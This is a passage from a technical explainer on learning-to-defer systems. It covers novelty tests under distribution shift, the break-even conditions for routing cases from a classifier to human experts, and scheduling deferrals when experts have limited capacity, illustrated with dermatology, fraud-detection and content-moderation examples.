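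Empty lists can also signal shift. With the thresholds set at 95%, no more than about 5% of familiar cases should have an empty list. If 20% of a large batch has empty lists, most of those cases must be unfamiliar. Pearson's system compares the actual share of empty lists in each batch with the expected share. When the actual share is higher, it gives the cases responsible for the excess priority for the experts' time.

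This design uses a hard cutoff, so a case just below the threshold goes to a person even if the classifier would have done better. Density-softmax gradually shifts the comparison between the classifier and the person as cases become less familiar, and may still leave a very unfamiliar case with the classifier.

### What the fraud experiment found

Pearson tested both designs on the synthetic bank account applications that Alves and colleagues used for FiFAR. A first model flagged about 29,000 applications as suspicious, of which 12% were fraudulent, and the deferral systems determined who should judge each one. Pearson trained the systems on flagged applications from three months, used the next month for validation and calibration, and tested them on the last month, with 20% of the test cases replaced by noisy versions. The highest noise setting added random noise with twice each numerical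 feature's normal spread and switched each categorical value with a probability of one half.

In the main comparison, the systems deferred 40% of cases to five synthetic experts, drawn from a pool of 15, each of whom had labelled a fifth of the training data. The plain learning-to-defer system used the one-vs-all approach without a density model. The rejection-only system deferred the cases with the lowest densities and ignored differences between experts. Each missed fraud had a cost of 1, and each wrongly rejected customer had a cost of 0.056. The table gives the average cost per 100 cases over five runs.

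| Noise | Conformal | Density-softmax | Plain learning to defer | Rejection only | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical features only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low, all features | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium, all features | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High, all features | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

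Under high noise, the conformal design's measured cost was 18% lower than that of plain learning to defer, and the 95% confidence intervals were far apart (4.83 ± 0.21 against 5.89 ± 0.18). Under numerical noise, the two tied, and density-softmax's small lead was well within the margin of error.

The conformal design did better under high noise than under low noise because heavily altered applications are easier to recognise as unfamiliar. Nearly all of them got an empty list, even with thresholds that few familiar cases would fail. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.68 on clean cases to 0.50 under high noise, which is no better than guessing. Density-softmax still sometimes assigned these high-noise cases to the classifier.

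Pearson also varied the noise, the number of experts, the deferral rate and the amount of expert data, which gave 500 settings. Plain learning to defer beat rejection alone in about 94% of the 120 settings with numerical, categorical or low noise and a deferral rate of 40% or 50%. Rejection alone did better in about 78% of the 200 settings with medium or high noise. These percentages don't cover the other 180 settings, which had numerical, categorical or low noise and deferral rates of 10% to 30%.

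These results support using a learned rule for familiar cases and a novelty test for very unfamiliar ones, but the experiment favored the novelty test in several ways. The deferral rate was twice the share of noisy cases, so the experts had capacity for every noisy case. The rejection-only system chose experts at random, while the conformal design sent empty-list cases to the expert with the best average, so part of the gap between the two may come from the choice of expert. Pearson simulated the experts as in FiFAR, by flipping correct labels. Noise in an application can therefore change the simulated experts' chance of error but cannot hide the label from them, as a scrambled income and address history might from a real analyst.

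The costs also make it hard to beat a simple policy of rejecting every flagged application without consulting experts. If 12% of the flagged applications in the test month were fraudulent, this policy would reject 88 legitimate applications per 100, at a cost of 0.056 each, or about 4.9 in total. Only three of the 25 averages in the table are lower, none by much more than 0.1. This is because Pearson's figure of 0.056 comes from the flagging model's own threshold, the point at which accepting and rejecting an application cost the same. For every application above that threshold, the model's score already favours rejection. The table is therefore better evidence about which routing method suits which kind of noise than about how much a bank would gain from any of them.

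### Where novelty tests fail

Unfamiliar cases are hardest to catch when they are close to the training data. If a new disease looks like a mole in photographs, it falls where training cases are plentiful, and the ratio of the densities stays low. In the clinic example, a ratio of 1 adds only 0.089 to the score, too little to reject a lesion with an expected error of 0.05. Even the best possible rule keeps such a lesion. The fraud results show the same tendency, with the conformal design saving 1.06 per 100 cases over plain learning to defer under high noise but only 0.37 under low noise.

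The choice of features can make the problem worse. Both of Pearson's designs measure density on features from a network trained to predict fraud, and such a network may discard details that don't help predict it. If a new kind of case differs from the training data only in the discarded details, it will look familiar.

Densities are also difficult to estimate when there are many features, and Pearson used 50. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with 50 dimensions, a typical point lies about seven units from the centre, where the density is less than a ten-billionth of its peak. Almost no training cases lie near the centre, so a strange input there would look more familiar than any real case.

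Pearson replies that conformal prediction only needs density scores to rank unfamiliar cases below familiar ones, and that earlier studies found the method effective despite poor density values. That defence doesn't extend to density-softmax, which multiplies logits by the density score and so depends on the score's size. In the worked example, the system defers the case at a score of 0.3 and keeps it at 0.4. The size depends partly on how the developer rescales the densities. Pearson divides each log-density by the largest one seen in training before converting it. A developer can check the scale on familiar cases held out from training. If many of them score well below 1, the system will discount sound predictions.

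The opposite failure is to flag novelty that doesn't affect the diagnosis. Suppose the clinic starts photographing patients against a blue cloth, and this makes the novelty test flag 30% of group A. The classifier is still right on 95% of these lesions, while the dermatologist is right on 90%. With the original mix of 80% A and 20% B, sending the flagged cases to the dermatologist raises the deferral rate from 20% to 44% and lowers system accuracy from 0.93 to 0.918.

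The theory makes this error easy to commit because it assigns the same high cost to any answer on an unfamiliar case. That makes sense for a disease that isn't among the classifier's labels, but a mole photographed on a blue cloth still has a correct label among them. The clinic can measure the cost instead of assuming it by comparing the classifier's and the dermatologist's answers on a sample of flagged cases with the confirmed diagnoses. In this example, c_ans would be 0.05 and c_rej 0.10, which would make the novelty term negative, and the clinic should add the new photographs to the data that define what is familiar.

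## Checking that experts do better than the model on unfamiliar cases

A novelty test can pick out the cases that look unlike the training data, but it carries no information about who would diagnose them better. Deferring them pays only if the expert's accuracy on those cases, less the cost of asking, exceeds the classifier's:

a_m − c > a_h

Here a_m is the expert's accuracy on the flagged cases, a_h is the classifier's, and c is the cost of one expert opinion as a fraction of the cost of one wrong diagnosis. Designers of deferral systems often assume that this condition holds because they believe people adapt to new situations and models don't. The assumption has turned out to be true for some kinds of unfamiliar cases and false for others.

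### The break-even calculation

Suppose 1,000 lesions reach the dermatology clinic in the shifted mix used earlier: 600 from group A, 200 from B and 200 from the new group C. A novelty test flags 220 of them: 180 from C and 40 false alarms from A. The classifier is right on 55% of C and 95% of A, so it would make 81 errors on the flagged C cases and 2 on the flagged A cases, or 83 in total.

A dermatologist who is right on 80% of C and 90% of A would make 36 + 4 = 40 errors on the same lesions, so deferring these lesions prevents 43 errors. In another clinic, where the novelty test works equally well but the dermatologist is right on only 50% of C and 90% of A, the dermatologist would make 90 + 4 = 94 errors, so deferral adds 11.

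| Dermatologist's accuracy on C | Errors if the classifier answers | Errors if the dermatologist answers | Net gain if asking is free | Net gain if each opinion costs a tenth of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 83 | 40 | 43 | 21 |
| 0.60 | 83 | 76 | 7 | −15 |
| 0.50 | 83 | 94 | −11 | −33 |

If consulting the dermatologist carries no penalty, deferral breaks even when the dermatologist's accuracy on C is about 0.56, slightly above the classifier's 0.55 because of the false alarms from A. If each consultation counts as a tenth of an error, the break-even accuracy rises to about 0.68.

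The false alarms matter more as the expert's advantage shrinks. If s is the share of flagged cases that really are from C, the gain per flagged case is

s · (advantage on C) − (1 − s) · (disadvantage on A) − c

The stronger dermatologist scores 0.25 higher than the model on C and 0.05 lower on A. If consulting the dermatologist is free, deferral is worthwhile as long as more than one flag in six is genuine. With a dermatologist who scores 0.57 on C, at least five flags in seven would have to be genuine.

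These sums count every error equally. A clinic that considers a missed melanoma worse than an unnecessary biopsy should replace the accuracies with averages that weight each type of error by its seriousness, as the fraud studies do. Pearson notes that an institution may also prefer or be required to have a person review unfamiliar cases for accountability. That is a legitimate reason to defer, but the clinic should know that deferring to the weaker dermatologist adds 11 errors per 220 cases.

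### People and networks on unfamiliar images

The belief that people cope better with unfamiliar inputs rests partly on vision research. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) compared people with well-known networks of the time on manipulated photographs. People recognised objects more reliably under nearly every manipulation. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very poorly on others, even when the distortions looked similar to people. On this evidence, a developer would expect people to do better than a model on any distortion missing from its training data.

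Three years later, most of that lead had gone. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of out-of-distribution images and tested newer networks on the same images. Some of these networks had trained on up to a billion pictures. The best networks exceeded the people's "feedforward" accuracy on most of the sets.

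That qualifier limits what the result means for deferral, because feedforward accuracy is what people achieve at a glance. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second before a noise pattern replaced it. A dermatologist can look for as long as necessary, tilt the lamp and ask the patient how long the lesion has been there. Training set size also matters. A grainy photograph or a sketch is probably now familiar to a network trained on a billion pictures, but a clinic's classifier, trained on perhaps ten thousand lesions, may be closer to the networks of 2018.

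Geirhos and colleagues also found that people and networks made mistakes on different images. This helps a deferral rule only if the rule can predict from the image which of the two will be right. A novelty test that sends every unfamiliar image to a person doesn't predict this, so whether it helps depends only on whether people are more accurate than the network on those images on average. Networks' mistakes may also be becoming more like people's. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) reported in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* that classifiers built from image-generating models came close to human accuracy on out-of-distribution images and matched human mistakes better than earlier models had.

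Scores on tests of adaptation to new tasks have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments that the player has not seen before, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. That September, the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% on a second harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI, but the standard figure is the one to compare with earlier models.

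A frozen skin classifier has none of that ability, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a clinic's dermatologists outperform its classifier on group C. It does show that general claims comparing people with models can quickly go out of date. An estimate of the expert's advantage applies to only one version of one model, so a clinic that replaces its classifier has to measure the advantage again.

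### Doctors and models on new sources and unseen diseases

Dermatology offers unusually direct evidence. *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms for pigmented skin lesion classification* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019) compared 511 readers from 63 countries with 139 algorithms at choosing among seven diagnoses. More than half of the readers were board-certified dermatologists, and the readers were given images in batches of 30. Some of the test images came from sources that were not represented in the algorithms' training data.

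The human experts did 11.4% worse than the three best algorithms on images from familiar sources and 3.6% worse on images from new ones. The algorithms were still ahead on new sources, though by about two-thirds less. A system that deferred every image from a new source to the experts would have got worse results on those images and used the experts' time as well.

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy images* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, in which 64 teams submitted 129 algorithms. The test set included diagnoses absent from the training data. Algorithms did better than expert dermatologists in most of the categories they had been trained on, but on images of the absent diagnoses, the dermatologists were right 26% of the time and the algorithms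 6%.

The labels are probably the reason. The correct diagnosis for an image from a new hospital is still one the algorithm was trained on. For an unseen disease, the only correct answer was "none of the others", for which the algorithm had no training examples. Instead, the top 25 algorithms classified nearly half of these images as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies.

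Deferral passes the break-even test on the unseen diseases, provided that an opinion costs less than a fifth as much as an error. But the dermatologists would still get 74 of every 100 such deferred images wrong. Like group D in the earlier example, these cases need a biopsy or a specialist centre, and a dermatologist's opinion on the photograph shouldn't be treated as final.

The evidence from ultrasound favours the experts more clearly. In the ovarian tumour study, the classifier's lead over the doctors disappeared on images from unseen hospitals and devices. Konuk and colleagues also show that the doctors did better than the model on images where its certainty was low, and that the best share of images to defer depends on the doctors' skill. Low certainty doesn't always mean that an image is unfamiliar, however, because images of familiar kinds can also be ambiguous.

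Two comparisons from 2025 involve large language models, and they disagree sharply:

- Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult published cases into a test in which the participant asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. Their system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, was right on 80% of cases, and generalist physicians on 20%.
- Datta and colleagues, in *Radiology's Last Exam*, used 50 difficult imaging cases. Board-certified radiologists were right on 83%, trainees on 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, on 30%.

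The choice of experts explains part of the disagreement. The physicians in the first study were generalists, working without reference books or colleagues on cases that would normally go to specialists. The radiologists in the second were specialists in the task itself. Both studies chose cases for their difficulty, but a difficult case isn't necessarily unfamiliar to a model. GPT-5 has also had several successors since. The 38-point gap between radiologists and trainees doesn't depend on the model, so it is the more durable finding for someone building a deferral system. It shows that the result of deferring a hard case to a person can depend heavily on who is on duty.

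### When the expert sees the classifier's answer

Many systems show the expert the classifier's answer along with the deferred case. In these systems, a_m in the break-even condition is the expert's accuracy after seeing that answer, which may be lower than their accuracy without it.

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on how people use a model's recommendations under covariate shift. Participants relied on the model more for out-of-distribution data than for familiar data, although the model was less reliable there. Making people aware that a model can perform differently on different data reduced this over-reliance. Letting them see charts of the data distributions and the model's performance did not seem to help.

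Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) report somewhat more encouraging results in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*. Their participants worked with a model on three prediction tasks, including whether a defendant would reoffend and which profession a short biography described. People helped by the model tended to do worse than the model alone, but the gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Interactive explanations made the model's help seem more useful to participants, but did little to improve their performance and may have reinforced their biases.

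Most of the people in these experiments were not specialists, and a dermatologist may be harder to sway. But if the stronger dermatologist adopts the classifier's answer on 40% of the flagged lesions, regardless of whether it is right, accuracy on C falls from 0.80 to 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70, and deferral prevents about 26 errors instead of 43. The clinic can avoid this by hiding the classifier's answer on cases that the novelty test flags, since the flag already marks that answer as unreliable.

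### How experiments build in the expert's advantage

Many deferral experiments use simulated experts or expert answers taken from other data. If the shift in such an experiment harms only the classifier, deferral will look good regardless of how real experts would perform on the shifted cases.

The online study by Dang and colleagues, for example, paired noisy CIFAR-10 images with answers that people had given to the clean originals. The paper does not describe any relabelling of the noisy versions. Its stated reason for the noise is "to make expert consultation meaningful", presumably because a good network makes few mistakes on clean images. Each expert knows four classes, and the experts' mistakes come mostly from the random answers that the study added for the other classes. If those random answers are right one time in ten, the first expert's average accuracy of 44.5% implies about 96%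 accuracy on the four known classes, as one would expect of a person looking at a clean photograph.

Even with this help, the experts were not always the better choice. The deferral rates in the paper add up to about 95% for the learned system and 55% for the confidence-threshold baseline. The reported accuracies imply that the baseline's classifier was right on about 88% of the images it kept, while the experts consulted by the learned system were right on about 68%. The learned system did better overall because it chose well among the experts, but it probably deferred many noisy images that a confident classifier would have got right.

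Bary and colleagues' second test had the opposite mismatch. Only the people saw distorted photographs, which makes deferral look worse than it should. Either way, the comparison fails because the people and the model were given different inputs.

In Pearson's fraud experiment, noise affects the simulated analysts' chance of error, but the effect may be mild. In the earlier FiFAR example, an analyst made each kind of error 12% of the time at z = 0. Suppose noise raises z, the weighted sum of the application's features, to 0.5. With α = 1, false alarms fall to 8% and missed frauds rise to 18%, so their average rises from 12% to 13%. With α = 4, the average would rise to 26%. How much noise harms the analysts therefore depends on α, which the developer chooses, whereas high noise reduced the classifier to guessing.

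The analysts also start with an advantage. Pearson drew each analyst's expected cost from a range centred on the classifier's cost on its own training data, about 4 per 100 cases. Models usually do better on their training data than on new cases, so the simulated analysts match a standard that the classifier itself is unlikely to reach in the test month. The results allow a rough check. With 40% of cases deferred at random under high noise, the average cost was 6.08 per 100. If the analysts kept to a cost of 4, the classifier's cost was

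(6.08 − 0.4 × 4) / 0.6 = 7.5

Costs fell as the system deferred more cases, which Pearson writes is consistent with experts outperforming the classifier under shift. The simulation was almost certain to produce this result, so it provides no evidence that real analysts would outperform a model under shift.

Density-softmax makes a similar assumption when it falls back on an expert's past average accuracy. In the dermatology clinic, that average is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.89. The classifier's accuracy on the 180 flagged lesions from group C is 0.55, so a clinic relying on this average would expect deferral to prevent 61 errors. Deferring to the stronger dermatologist would prevent only 45, and deferring to the weaker one would add 9.

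A fairer simulation would treat the expert's accuracy on altered cases as unknown. The developer could start with the expert's accuracy on familiar cases, lower it step by step until it falls below the classifier's, and report the level at which deferral stops helping. Readers could then compare that level with what is known about the actual experts.

### Measuring the expert's advantage on one's own cases

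A clinic can settle the question for its own staff with a sample of flagged lesions. It should choose them at random, because dermatologists who pick their own will tend to pick the ones they recognise. It should also have the classifier and the dermatologist answer the same lesions, which makes the comparison more precise. If n₁ is the number of lesions that only the dermatologist got right, n₂ the number that only the classifier got right, and n the size of the sample, the estimated advantage and its standard error are

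d = (n₁ − n₂) / n

SE = √(n₁ + n₂ − (n₁ − n₂)²/n) / n

Suppose the sample has 100 lesions from group C. If the stronger dermatologist and the classifier err independently, the dermatologist alone will be right on about 36 lesions and the classifier alone on about 11. The dermatologist's estimated advantage is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 38. Even the lower end of that interval justifies deferral if an opinion costs less than 12% of what an error costs.

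For the weaker dermatologist, the same sample would give an estimate of −5 points with an interval from about −19 to 9, and showing that the difference is real would take more than 750 lesions. The clinic may not need to show this, because when the dermatologist and the model are this close, the wrong choice adds about 9 errors in 180 lesions, and the clinic can usually choose based on the price of an opinion.

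The correct labels have to come from a source other than the dermatologist being tested. If the clinic records the dermatologist's opinion as the final diagnosis, the dermatologist will be counted as right every time. Biopsies solve this only if the clinic biopsies the lesion or follows up the patient regardless of how the model and the dermatologist classified the lesion. Otherwise the sample will lack the lesions that both wrongly classified as harmless.

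An evaluation should report results separately for each kind of novelty. In the dermatology studies, the experts did worse than the model on images from new sources but better on unseen diseases, and an average over the two could hide both results. An estimate for group C is also weak evidence about the next new lesion type. When one appears, the clinic could defer the first 50 cases to its dermatologist and confirm every diagnosis. If the accuracies matched those for group C, deferring would prevent about 12 errors with the stronger dermatologist and add 2 or 3 with the weaker one. The clinic would also learn whether its dermatologist does better than the model on the new type.

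The conditions of the test matter as much as the choice of lesions. A dermatologist who examines patients in person should do so in the test too, because accuracy on photographs alone may understate the dermatologist's accuracy on deferred cases. The mix of cases also affects how people judge each one. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

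In a queue of flagged lesions, the dermatologist sees a different mix of cases than usual and knows why they are there. Seeing only strange cases may lead the dermatologist to expect rare diseases and overcall them, or may make odd moles harder to recognize without ordinary ones for comparison. Long runs of hard cases are also tiring. The clinic should therefore split its sample at random. It can mix one half, unmarked, into the dermatologist's ordinary list and present the other half exactly as the deployed system would, in a separate queue and with whatever the system displays. The unmarked half measures how well the dermatologist can diagnose these lesions. The clinic should use the accuracy from the queue in the break-even condition, because deferred cases will arrive that way.

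## Setting thresholds when experts have limited time

The break-even condition in the previous section assumes a fixed cost c for each expert opinion. When dermatologists can review only a limited number of lesions a day, each opinion also has an opportunity cost, because another lesion goes unreviewed. That opportunity cost rises sharply when unfamiliar cases arrive, which is also when expert opinions are most needed.

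Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 lesions a day and its dermatologists have time for 200. The novelty test flags 5% of familiar lesions and 90% of unfamiliar ones, and the learned rule defers 10% of the rest. On an ordinary day, with no unfamiliar lesions, the test flags 50 and the rule defers 95 of the other 950, for a total of 145. If group C then grows to 20% of cases, the test flags 40 familiar lesions and 180 from C, and the rule defers 78 of the remaining 780. The total is now 298, which is 98 more than the dermatologists can examine.

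Fixed thresholds produce this overflow. A fixed deferral rate of 14.5% prevents it, but leaves 55 of the 200 places empty. Even if group C got all 145 deferrals, 35 of its flagged lesions would stay with a classifier that is right on only 55% of them.

### Choosing which cases get a place

The clinic could fill its 200 places in order of arrival, by novelty score or by expected gain, which is the dermatologist's chance of being right minus the classifier's. As before, suppose the 40 false alarms come from group A, where the dermatologist is 5 points worse than the classifier. Suppose also that the learned rule's 78 deferrals come from group B, where the dermatologist is 15 points better. The system has only the average gain among flagged lesions and among the rule's deferrals, and novelty scores do not separate group C from the false alarms. The table gives the expected number of extra correct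 diagnoses per day, compared with leaving every lesion to the classifier.

| Order of service | Dermatologist scores 0.80 on C | Scores 0.60 on C | Scores 0.50 on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 36.7 | 12.6 | 0.5 |
| Highest novelty | 39.1 | 6.4 | −10.0 |
| Largest expected gain | 39.1 | 15.6 | 11.7 |

With the strongest dermatologist, ranking lesions by novelty gives the same order as ranking them by expected gain, because the average gain is 0.195 for a flagged lesion and 0.15 for one from B. With the other two dermatologists, reviewing the most novel lesions first is worse than ignoring novelty. The weakest dermatologist should see only the 78 lesions from B, which leaves 122 places empty, so the clinic has no shortage of places.

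Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that a system with one reviewer who has time for k cases should defer the k cases with the largest expected saving, stopping early if the saving falls to zero. Each extra case the reviewer has time for then saves no more than the one before it. The choice of cases can matter more than their number. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), where a model labels the pixels of an image, one policy removed 48.8% of the error by deferring 10.9% of pixels, while another removed 42.4% by deferring 25%.

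The value of one more place is called its shadow price. Wu, Kher and Smyth prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) that the best policy subtracts each decision-maker's shadow price from their expected accuracy and gives the case to whoever then scores highest. On the clinic's busy day, the strongest dermatologist's shadow price is 0.195, because 20 flagged lesions are still waiting when the places run out. On an ordinary day it is zero, so no fixed value of c suits both days.

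To follow the price as cases arrive, Wu and colleagues keep a counter Q for each decision-maker:

Q_new = max(0, Q + I − α)

Here, I is 1 if that decision-maker gets the current case and 0 otherwise, and α is the target share of cases. The system subtracts a multiple of Q from the decision-maker's estimated accuracy, so after a run of deferrals, the decision-maker needs a higher estimated accuracy to get the next case. The method controls the share of cases deferred, not the hours spent on them, so with a target of 20%, a day with 2,000 lesions would bring the dermatologists about 400.

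The clinic also has to update its estimate of how much deferring a flagged case helps. On an ordinary day all 50 flags are false alarms, and deferring them loses 2.5 correct diagnoses. When a new group arrives, the clinic doesn't know how much deferring its cases would help, so it should reserve some deferrals to find out. A pilot in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the danger of keeping no reserve. An agent could ask a language model for advice a limited number of times, and its goal moved halfway through training. By then, every method had used all but about one of its questions.

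### How error costs set the threshold

So far every error has counted equally. Suppose instead that a missed melanoma costs 100 units, an unnecessary biopsy 3 and a dermatologist's opinion 1. Let r be the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong, p the chance of melanoma and a the dermatologist's accuracy, which Yu and colleagues assume is the same for both diagnoses. The system should defer when

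r · (cost of that error) > 1 + (1 − a) · (100p + 3(1 − p))

The left-hand side is the expected cost of keeping the case, and the right-hand side is the cost of the dermatologist's opinion plus the expected cost of the dermatologist's mistakes. If the dermatologist is never wrong, the system defers a "benign" answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/100 and a "melanoma" answer when that chance exceeds 1/3, so it needs a separate confidence threshold for each answer.

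Deferring is worthwhile in fewer cases when the dermatologist is less accurate. If the classifier calls a lesion benign and the chance of melanoma is 2%, keeping the case costs 2 units. Deferring it costs 1.25 if the dermatologist is right 95% of the time, but 2.24 if the dermatologist is right 75% of the time, in which case the system should keep it. A shortage of places has a similar effect, because the shadow price adds to the cost of an opinion. If a place is worth 2 units to another patient, the opinion effectively costs 3. With a perfect dermatologist, the threshold for deferring "benign" answers then rises to 3%, and the system no longer defers any "melanoma" answers.

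The 100:3:1 ratio, which Yu and colleagues call illustrative, comes from their own task of predicting on which days the Columbia River would be warm enough to harm salmon. It sets one threshold at 1%, where risk is hard to estimate accurately. Their learned estimator, fitted to 1,195 days with an error rate of 8.2%, ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than plain confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). However, its loss was higher, at 0.567 units a day against 0.416 for plain confidence, and it sent 44% of days to review against 31%.

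They then applied the system to ten other river stations, where the classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, reviewing every day cost 1 unit a day and was the lowest-cost policy at eight stations. The novelty test flagged every day at every station, so it could not help choose which days to review under a quota, and no other ranking was reliably best. When a simulated expert who was right 95% of the time reviewed half of all days, ranking by the learned estimator cost 1.773 a day, ranking by confidence cost 1.778, and using the classifier alone cost 1.865. The policies had to fill the quota even with reviews they expected to cost more than they saved, so costs might have been lower if the quota had been only an upper limit. Still, a clinic that opens a new site should not expect its old risk scores to identify the right cases to review when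 it can't review them all.

### Assigning a whole batch of cases

When there are several experts, the best one for a case may be more useful on another. Suppose two dermatologists can each take one case, and there are two lesions to diagnose. The first dermatologist has a 0.90 chance of being right on either lesion, while the second has a 0.88 chance on the first lesion and 0.60 on the second. A system that assigns lesions one at a time gives the first lesion to the first dermatologist, so the expected number of correct diagnoses is 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50. Swapping the assignments raises it to 0.88 + 0.90 = 1.78.

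DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints), which Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) present in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, finds such swaps by assigning a batch of cases together. For each case i, the possible decisions d are the classifier's two automatic answers and deferral to each expert j. Let A(i, d) be 1 if the system takes decision d on case i and 0 otherwise. DeCCaF maximises

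Σ_i Σ_d P(correct | x_i, d) · A(i, d)

subject to two constraints:

- Σ_i A(i, j) = H(b, j) for every expert j, where H(b, j) is the number of cases that expert can take in batch b.
- Σ_d A(i, d) = 1 for every case i, so that each case gets exactly one decision.

The developer can replace the equals sign in the capacity constraint with "at most", which lets the system leave expert capacity unused when the classifier would do better. The system uses H only when it assigns a batch, so a clinic can change H every morning to match the rota without retraining. A general-purpose solver searches for the best assignment, and Alves and colleagues saw no significant improvement after it had run for 60 seconds.

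The probabilities come from two models trained separately. One is an ordinary classifier. The other takes a case and an expert's identity and predicts whether that expert would be right. Each past case therefore needs an answer from only one expert, and what the model learns from one expert's cases can inform its estimates for the others. In the experiment, past cases had gone to analysts at random, which would not be true in a clinic that already assigns cases by a rule.

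To account for unequal costs, DeCCaF gives each fraudulent training case a weight of 1 and each legitimate one a weight of λ, the cost of wrongly rejecting a customer relative to missing a fraud. This works for choosing the best decision on a single case, but when cases compete for experts' limited time, the objective above ignores how much is at stake in each. With λ = 0.057, the average weight is 0.53 for an application with a 50% chance of fraud and 0.076 for one with a 2% chance, so the same gap in weighted accuracy saves seven times as much on the first. A developer can correct this by multiplying each case's probabilities by its average weight, p + λ(1 − p), where p is the unweighted chance of fraud.

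Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on flagged bank account applications with nine synthetic analysts. Like Pearson, they derived the middle value of λ from the flagging model's threshold t. The formula λ = t/(1 − t) gives about 0.054 for their threshold of 0.051, but they report and use 0.057. The one-vs-all system in the table has a separate model for each expert and assigns each case to the highest-scoring expert who still has capacity. Costs are per 100 flagged applications.

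| False-alarm rate of the flagging model | λ | Reject all | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
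| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF's costs were 6% to 15% lower than those of one-vs-all, a significant difference in five of the six settings. In the top row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of runs. Its lead over the classifier alone is less informative, because Alves and colleagues designed the analysts so that their decisions would cost at most 70% as much as rejecting everything. DeCCaF differs from one-vs-all in both its shared model of the experts and its use of a solver to assign cases jointly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the solver's contribution.

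The analysts had time to handle about 90% of the flagged applications, so the experiment tested how to divide work among them but not how to manage a surge. A developer can simulate a surge with the method that Alves and colleagues use in FiFAR. They cap the share of each batch that can go to people, vary each analyst's capacity around its average with a spread of 20%, and remove a chosen fraction of the team at random. To complete the test, the developer would also add unfamiliar cases to some batches.

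### Queues and delay

Cases beyond the day's capacity can wait, but only if the surge is short. With 298 deferrals and 200 places a day, the clinic's backlog grows by 98 a day. After five days, 490 lesions are waiting, and a new one joining the back of the queue waits about two and a half days. Once the mix of cases returns to normal, the clinic has 55 spare places a day and needs nine days to catch up.

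*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. In the paper's model, an algorithm decides at once whether each post stays up, and that decision stands until a reviewer confirms or reverses it. Platforms typically send posts to review when estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that the queue overflows when many borderline posts arrive, and that when few arrive, reviewers sit idle while mistakes outside the thresholds go uncorrected.

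Their rule adds a post to the queue if the loss that review could prevent exceeds the delay it would impose on other posts. The preventable loss is the expected harm per hour of the better provisional decision, multiplied by the time the post would stay in circulation. The delay is the number of similar posts already waiting, weighted to set the balance between the two. Reviewers next take a post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

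How close a post is to the borderline is a poor guide to how much loss can be prevented. Suppose posts of one type do 10 units of harm with probability 0.1 and 1 unit of good otherwise. Removing them all loses an average of 0.9 units per post. Posts of another type are equally likely to do 0.2 units of harm or 0.2 units of good. These posts are closer to the borderline, but keeping them all or removing them all loses an average of only 0.1 units per post.

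Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the threshold should move with the queue when a language model answers questions and experts review some of them. In their main experiment, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each question in the queue 0.03 per round, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. In the last round, when no later questions can get stuck behind this one, their formulas give the threshold

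1 − 0.25 − (0.03/0.35) · (b + 0.65)

where b is the number of questions waiting. With an empty queue, the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below 0.69. With five waiting, that falls to 0.27. The queue holds eight, and when it is full the system cannot defer at all.

On three sets of questions, accounting for the queue generally reduced costs substantially when reviews were slow, but made no difference when experts finished every review before the next question arrived. Both models assume that the reviewer is always right.

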